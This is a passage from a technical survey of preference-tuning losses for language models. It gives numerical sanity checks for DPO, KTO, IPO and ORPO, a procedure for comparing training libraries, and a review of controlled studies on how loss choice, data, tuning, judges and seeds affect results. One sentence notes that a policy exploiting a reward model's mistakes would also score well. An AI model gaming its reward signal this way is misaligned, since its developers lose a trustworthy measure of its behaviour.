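The experiment is still more useful than a comparison of documentation, because it holds the model, data and objective fixed. Its results suggest that the backends probably don't differ much for short LoRA runs on small models. Full fine-tuning, longer runs and other losses need separate tests.

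### Tests of agreement

The cheapest test is the first loss. With identical policy and reference models, dropout off and no optimiser step taken, DPO must give log 2, about 0.693, for every pair. KTO must give 0.5 for every response when both weights are 1. IPO must give 1/(4β²), which is 25 at β = 0.1. A different value often points to the fault:

| First DPO loss | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 5.545 | the trainer added eight microbatches without dividing |
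| 0.127 for the running example's pair | the program left out the reference model |
| well above or below 0.693 for some pairs only | stale cached values |
| slightly different each time | dropout |
| slightly off by the same amount each time | different precision in the two models |

Developers should look at individual pairs as well as the average, because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

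This test misses many faults. When the two models are identical, every log-ratio is zero, regardless of the template, mask or length limit. The loss is also the same whether the program sums or averages over tokens, and for any value of β in DPO. The test would even pass if the program swapped the chosen and rejected responses.

A second check therefore needs two models that differ. The simplest version skips the models and passes the running example's four log-probabilities, −18, −43, −20 and −40, directly to the loss function. With β = 0.1, the results should be:

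| Loss | Expected value | Value with a common fault |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.974 if the labels are swapped, 0.684 if averaged |
| KTO, z0 = 0.5 | 0.463 and 0.413 | 0.537 and 0.587 if the labels are swapped |
| IPO, summed | 0 | 23.3 if averaged |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.956 | about 0.9 if the preference term uses sums |

(ORPO ignores the two reference values and also needs the token counts, 20 and 40.)

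These numbers test the formula but not the path from text to log-probabilities. To check that path, a developer can run two libraries on the same small batch with the same weights, in fp32 and with dropout off, and compare them in this order:

1. Compare the token numbers, including start and end tokens. Decoding them back into text makes a wrong template easy to see.
2. Compare the masks that determine which tokens count.
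3. Compare the log-probability of each token under the policy and under the reference model.
4. Compare the loss for each example, then the norm of the gradient.
5. Take one optimiser step and repeat the comparison.

The first disagreement shows where the fault is. Comparing only the total loss is a weaker test, because the effects of an extra start token and a missing end token could partly cancel out. Token log-probabilities should agree to several decimal places in fp32, but bf16 needs a looser tolerance.

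NVIDIA's NeMo RL code has a measure that suits the third step. It exponentiates the absolute difference between each token's two log-probabilities and averages the results. Perfect agreement gives 1. If all 60 tokens in the running example differ by 0.02 nats, the measure is 1.02. If 59 agree and one differs by 3 nats, it is 1.32, so a large disagreement on a single token stands out. NVIDIA uses the measure to compare the generation engine with the training engine, but it works equally well for two training libraries.

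A final test is to split one batch into microbatches of different sizes. Eight pairs should produce the same DPO gradient, apart from rounding, whether the trainer processes them together or one at a time. Even correct KTO code will fail this test, because its estimate of z0 depends on the microbatch.

### What a paper should report

Since release 0.12.0, TRL has had a command, `trl env`, that prints the versions of Python, PyTorch, Transformers and other packages along with the type of GPU. TRL also adds package versions to the model cards it generates. This takes care of the software, but the author still has to supply the settings that determine what the software computed. A paper that compares losses should give at least the following:

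- **Code:** the library and its version or commit, any tool that wraps or modifies it, and any change to the loss function.
- **Text:** the chat template, the treatment of start and end tokens, the length limit, which end of a long sequence the program keeps, and how many examples it shortened.
- **Score:** which tokens count, whether the loss uses sums or averages, the exact loss type, and every coefficient with its place in the formula.
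- **Reference model:** which checkpoint it is, whether it changes during training, and whether its values come from a cache or from switching off an adapter.
- **Batches:** the number of examples per device, the number of devices and accumulation steps, and the rule for averaging over tokens, responses and microbatches.
- **Optimisation:** the optimiser, learning rate and schedule, warm-up, number of passes over the data, and limit on the gradient norm.
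- **Numerics:** the format of the stored weights and of the calculations, any quantisation, the LoRA settings, dropout, the attention kernel, and the random seeds.

Publishing the complete configuration file is easier than writing all this out, but the file must include the defaults in effect when the run began. A file that records only the user's changes will describe different settings once the library changes its defaults. The first logged loss is also worth including because it takes one line and lets a reader check several of these settings at once.

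## What controlled comparisons show

We can attribute a difference between two trained models to the loss only if both had the same data, starting model and amount of tuning. Few studies meet all three conditions. In those that come closest, models trained with well-tuned losses usually score within a few points of each other, and changing the data or the training procedure often affects scores more than changing the loss.

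### HALOs against other losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested in 2024 whether human-aware losses (HALOs) produce better models than other losses. They trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7 to 30 billion) with each of two HALOs, DPO and offline PPO, and two other losses, SLiC and conditional SFT. The training data combined three collections of human feedback. GPT-4 then compared each model's response with the one that SFT would have used as its target. People wrote many of these targets, so a 50 per cent win rate was hard to reach.

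The HALOs did at least as well as the other two losses at every size, but after a correction for multiple comparisons the gap was significant only for the two models with 13 billion parameters or more, Llama-13B and Llama-30B. These were also the only models to reach 50 per cent, and only when trained with a HALO. In the four of the seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, training on feedback added almost nothing to SFT alone, so those models were of little use for comparing losses.

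Offline PPO matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, where it did clearly worse. Since offline PPO used only +1 and −1 as rewards, Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that a loss with the right built-in assumptions can make up for a crude reward. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that both methods make the chosen responses in the same dataset more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

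The experiment gives stronger evidence about the four losses it tested than about HALOs as a family. There are six ways to pick two losses out of four, so a random ranking would put the two HALOs in the top two places one time in six. Testing more prompts makes the ranking of these four more certain but doesn't increase the number of losses compared.

The two groups also differ in that DPO and offline PPO compare the policy with a reference model, while conditional SFT and the simplified SLiC in these experiments do not. Any benefit of a reference model would therefore look like a benefit of being a HALO.

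Ethayarajh and colleagues compared all four losses in the HALOs library, using the same settings apart from the hyperparameters unique to each loss. The shared hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, came from the DPO paper and therefore favour DPO. They report no repeated training runs. They acknowledge that it is difficult to say whether HALOs are better than non-HALOs in general, because both classes are so diverse, and claim only that the existing methods that qualified as HALOs did better than those that didn't.

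### KTO against DPO

In the same test, KTO and DPO performed similarly at every model size when SFT came first. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

For a closer comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset and had people as well as GPT-4 judge the results. They sampled 256 conversations from the test set and sent them to an annotation service, whose workers chose between the model's reply and the one in the dataset. The workers skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each loss. The table gives win rates with 90 per cent intervals:

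| Judge | KTO | DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.2 ± 3.6 | 60.0 ± 3.7 | 5.2 |
| People | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 10.8 |

The human result is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the GPT-4 result is not. People preferred the KTO model's reply 156 times and the DPO model's 133 times. KTO trained on one response per prompt scored 63.1 with GPT-4 as the judge, so its lead over DPO was well within the uncertainty.

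GPT-4 was a rough substitute for the human judges. It agreed with them on 68.7 per cent of the KTO comparisons and 65.9 per cent of the DPO ones. Two independent judges with the win rates in the table would agree by chance on about 57 and 52 per cent, respectively.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a theorem may explain why people saw a bigger gap. In the running example, adding 1 to both implied rewards (0.2 and −0.3) keeps their margin at 0.5, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But with a fixed reference point of zero, the values under KTO's logistic curve rise from 0.55 and 0.43 to 0.77 and 0.67. Fitting preferences therefore doesn't determine how much value each response has. People may respond to that value, though the theorem doesn't show that they do.

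The gap could also widen if a model keeps writing after it has answered. In a published sample, Llama-30B trained with SFT and then DPO answered a question about television shows and went on to write several more turns for both the user and the assistant. Judges may reject such a reply even if it begins well. It is unclear whether the Mistral model did this often.

The intervals in the table account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, because each win rate comes from a single trained model.

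The comparison on Zephyr-β-SFT has the same limitation. KTO averaged 39.9 over six benchmarks, against 36.1 for DPO and 35.9 for the SFT model that both started from. More than half of KTO's net lead over DPO came from one benchmark, GSM8K. DPO improved on the SFT model by only 0.2, which suggests that the settings didn't suit it, even though they were DPO's defaults.

### PPO against DPO

A fair comparison between PPO and DPO is harder to design, because PPO also needs a reward model and trains the model on its own responses. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two on dialogue, safety and programming, and concluded that PPO did better on all three. They built their PPO implementation on DeepSpeed-Chat, an RLHF library, and improved it step by step, whereas their main DPO experiments varied the data and the starting model. They reported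 single values without error margins.

The improvements to PPO mattered more than its name. The table shows the share of introductory problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, that CodeLlama-34B solved with at least one of five attempts:

| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 |
| + gradual updates to the reference model | 44.4 |

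An iterative form of DPO, which trains on the model's own programs, scored 34.2. DPO was far better than the first version of PPO but far worse than the last. The smallest models don't fit the general conclusion either. With CodeLlama-7B, SFT alone scored 30.0, higher than PPO (29.4) and iterative DPO (20.9).

DPO was just as sensitive to its data. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and measured how often the model's answers were safe:

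| Training | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO from a general SFT model | 55.4 |
| + SFT on safe responses first | 71.8 |
| + removing pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8 |
| + removing pairs with two safe responses | 95.8 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9 |
| PPO | 99.5 |

The first five rows all use the same loss. Better data closed the safety gap completely but not the helpfulness gap. On helpfulness, PPO scored 1.69 and the fourth round of iterative DPO scored −2.96.

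On dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer above DPO's in 42 per cent of cases and below it in 30 per cent. PPO's lead was smaller against iterative DPO, which learns from its own responses, at 36 per cent to 28. A separate reward model, which neither method trained on, scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. On that measure, iterative DPO closed about 60 per cent of the gap between DPO and PPO.

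The CodeContests result is the most dramatic but the least informative. On this set of harder programming problems, PPO solved 22.4 per cent and DPO solved none, because the DPO model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. SFT alone solved 15.2 per cent, so the DPO run had destroyed an ability the model already had. That looks more like a collapsed run than the limit of what DPO can do. The two methods also used different information, since PPO trained on test results for the model's own programs, while DPO trained only on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset.

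Xu and colleagues also prove that every policy PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises it, because DPO can move probability to responses outside the preference data. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) treats the choice of algorithm as one factor among several. It compares the two algorithms across many datasets and also examines better reward models and different prompts for PPO's training. Only PPO can use a stronger reward model or unlabelled prompts. A survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes PPO as competitive with DPO or stronger on difficult tasks, provided it is tuned carefully and trained on fresh samples from the policy.

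### Eight losses, each with its own tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, come closest to isolating the effect of the loss. They trained models with eight offline losses after the same SFT stage and on the same preference pairs. For each loss in each setting, they tried at least 24 combinations of hyperparameters, drawn from at least six values of β and four learning rates. The main text doesn't name a training library or describe repeated runs, but the researchers checked that the main result holds for each loss's three best configurations, not only the single best.

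Their main distinction is between pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the two responses, and pointwise losses, which score each response separately. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of demanding prompts, and for Llama 3.2 3B on summaries of Reddit posts:

| Loss | Type | Reference model | ArenaHard (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | pairwise | no | 21.5 | 91.6 |
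| ORPO | pairwise | no | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| IPO | pairwise | yes | 19.1 | 91.4 |
| DPO | pairwise | yes | 19.0 | 91.2 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | yes | 17.3 | 92.6 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | yes | 15.2 | 91.4 |
| NCA | pointwise | yes | 15.1 | 91.8 |
| ASFT | pointwise | no | 13.5 | 87.2 |

On ArenaHard, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so the probability of this happening by chance is one in 70. The same test for HALOs could not have given a probability below one in six. Losses with neighbouring scores are harder to rank, because each ArenaHard score has an uncertainty of nearly two points.

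The pattern depends on the task. On summaries, seven of the eight losses finished within 2.4 points of each other, and a pointwise loss came first. The 3-billion-parameter model's results on general instructions overlapped. Mistral 7B showed the same clear split as Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics, the pairwise losses matched or beat the pointwise ones with two Qwen models.

These results don't support the idea that HALOs have a general advantage. SimPO and ORPO have no reference model and fail the invariance test, yet both scored at least as well as DPO. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues changed the published version of ORPO by removing its SFT term, training the model with SFT beforehand, and adding a β inside the sigmoid. In a preliminary experiment, the first two changes together raised ORPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8 to 24.1, while adding the SFT stage alone gave only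 13.4. Tuning β added about 3.5 points in the main set-up.

KTO isn't among the eight losses, but APO-Zero differs only by a constant from KTO with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. APO-Zero scored highest of the pointwise losses on ArenaHard, 1.7 points behind DPO, which is within the uncertainty. Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO ahead of DPO, so the order of these two losses doesn't carry over reliably from one set-up to another.

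The proposed explanation for the split is that the losses treat the general level of a prompt's implied rewards differently. Suppose both log-ratios in the running example have fallen by 10, to −8 and −13, and β is 0.1. DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with the same weight, 0.378, so the pushes cancel and put no direct pressure on the level. APO-Zero pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.214 and the rejected one down with 0.168, which leaves a net upward push of 0.046. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to correct such levels, even for pairs it already ranks correctly, while DPO can use that capacity for harder pairs.

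On this account, an easy task leaves spare capacity and a very hard one leaves too little for either type of loss, so the two types differ only at intermediate difficulty. The hypothesis fits the results, and the researchers support it with toy experiments, but they defined "intermediate difficulty" after seeing where the gap appeared. Under this hypothesis, DPO's indifference to the overall level, usually considered a weakness, is a strength.

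Xiao and colleagues provide a counterexample, if their results hold up. Their loss, SimPER, subtracts the chosen response's geometric mean token probability from the rejected one's, which gives 0.341 − 0.407 = −0.065 for the running example. SimPER is pointwise because it scores each response separately, yet they report that it beats earlier methods by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.

### Judges, length, temperature and seeds

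Changing the evaluation can reverse the ranking of the same trained models. In the preliminary experiment of Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO after SFT beat DPO by 24.1 to 23.4 on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score. DPO led by 20.0 to 17.8 on the raw win rate, and it also led on ArenaHard. Neither AlpacaEval 2 lead is much larger than its uncertainty, and either loss could be reported as the winner depending on which score is used.

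Sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, made less difference in the one test available. Ethayarajh and colleagues generated AlpacaEval 2 responses from their Mistral-7B models at temperatures from 0 to 1, and KTO beat DPO at every temperature tested. KTO's lead in this case is therefore unlikely to be due to a temperature that happened to favor it. The test provides little evidence about losses that change the variety of the output more strongly.

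The choice of judge has a much larger effect when the judge also supplies the training labels. With a weak judge, Oh and colleagues reported win rates above 90 per cent for online DPO, although benchmark accuracy fell in some runs. With a stronger judge and Qwen3-1.7B, online DPO produced win rates of only about 50 to 60 per cent. Comparing win rates from different judges could therefore have favoured the worse models.

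Sun and colleagues avoid one part of this problem by treating a large reward model as the true source of preferences. The reward model labels the training pairs and scores the results, so the test directly measures how well a loss satisfies the preferences it was trained on. They tune on 1,024 prompts, then test on another 1,024 and on the 805 from AlpacaEval. In a first experiment with three runs per condition, training on prompts similar to the test prompts gave higher reward scores than training on synthetic ones. MT-Bench scores varied too much to show any difference, so a single MT-Bench score is weak evidence for one loss over another. The drawback is that a policy that learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes will also score well.

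The random seed can affect results more than the choice of loss. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on harmlessness data with randomly selected pairs, benchmark accuracy fell by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1. Accuracy collapsed with some seeds and hardly changed with others. If a comparison used only one seed per loss, such a collapse would look like a defect in the loss. The risk seems to depend on the base model. Selecting pairs by the model's uncertainty prevented the collapses in Gemma-2B but made far less difference with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, which Oh and colleagues describe as stronger base models.

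Unequal tuning produces a more systematic error. Suppose 24 configurations of a loss are equally good, but their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 24 will score about two points above the true average. A new method that gets 24 attempts therefore has an advantage of about two points over a baseline that gets one. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every loss the same search. Sun and colleagues chose settings on separate prompts, which keeps this inflation out of the final score.

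Equal tuning budgets are harder to define when losses have different numbers of hyperparameters. Xiao and colleagues count one for DPO and IPO, two for SimPO and SLiC, and three for KTO. Trying every combination of six values per hyperparameter would take six runs for DPO, 36 for SimPO and 216 for KTO, before any search over learning rates. If every loss got six runs, DPO's search would be complete, but KTO's would cover only 6 of its 216 combinations. Xiao and colleagues use this as an argument for SimPER, which has no hyperparameters in its loss but still needs a learning rate.

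A baseline may differ from the loss it is named after. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, add PPO-style clipping to DPO and KTO and compare the results with the originals on three small models, the largest with 1 billion parameters. They report that the clipped versions match or exceed the originals in preference accuracy and drift less from the reference model when trained repeatedly on the same data. But their formula for KTO sets the reference point to the average log-ratio per token of the chosen responses in the batch, not the log-ratio of mismatched pairs. If the batch held only the running example's pair, the reference point would be 0.1 and the losses 0.475 and 0.401, while KTO with z0 = 0.5 gives 0.463 and 0.413. The losses are close in this example, but a baseline that measures chosen responses against their own average is a different loss,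 so its results shouldn't count for or against KTO.

### Inductive bias against data and tuning

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that much of a loss's success is due to its inductive bias, meaning its built-in assumptions about which examples to learn from and how strongly. Their best evidence comes from changing one part of a loss at a time. For example, replacing KTO's value function with the one from DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points. The split between pairwise and pointwise losses also supports this general view, because it persisted after separate tuning on two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models.

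However, the two findings conflict on which bias is good. KTO's designers think it helps to score each response against a common reference point, because the level of a reward may carry information about how people value the response. Gorbatovski and colleagues find that losses that depend on this level do worse. Both findings are open to doubt, because the KTO paper describes separate tuning for only one of its altered versions, the one without a reference model, and the advantage of pairwise losses disappears on easier tasks and with a smaller model.

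The rival view is that data, tuning and online sampling explain most of the reported differences between losses. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO produced between 55 and 96 per cent safe answers, depending on the starting model and the preference pairs. In the humanline experiments, moving from offline to online data raised the length-adjusted scores of DPO, KTO and GRPO by 5 to 10 points each, while the three losses stayed within 3 points of one another on either kind of data. Sun and colleagues report that an online algorithm built from the components that worked best in their tests outperformed existing algorithms, though that comparison changes both the loss and the data.

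Those who argue that a loss's inductive bias matters can reply that the humanline variants recovered most of the online advantage on that measure without new data, by changing how the loss uses its reference model. They can add that the loss determines which data a developer can use. For a company with a million ratings of single answers and no preference pairs, being able to train on those ratings with KTO matters more than a two-point difference on ArenaHard.

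That last argument is the strongest reason to care about the choice of loss, but it concerns what a loss accepts as input, not how well it learns from the same input. When the input is the same, the evidence favours those who doubt that the choice matters much. The largest well-controlled effect of the loss so far is an average gap of about 5 points on ArenaHard between pairwise and pointwise losses, while moving ORPO's SFT out of the loss and into a separate stage added 9 points on AlpacaEval 2. This is only a rough comparison, because the benchmarks differ and the move changed the loss as well as the procedure. No one has shown that belonging to the HALO family predicts performance once each loss has its own tuning.

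*From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) compares DPO, ORPO and KTO on classifying text about mental health. It runs each method family under separate profiles, including an untuned baseline, a tuned version and one that corrects for unbalanced data, which shows how much tuning contributes to the score. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests the same three losses on material from a different domain than the training data.

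Settling the dispute would take an experiment that tests each loss with offline data and with online data, tunes each combination separately, and repeats the best configurations with new seeds. Testing 24 configurations for each combination of four losses and two kinds of data would take 192 training runs. Repeating the best configuration for each of the eight combinations three times would add only 24 more, so a study with enough compute to tune its losses properly will usually have enough for the extra seeds.
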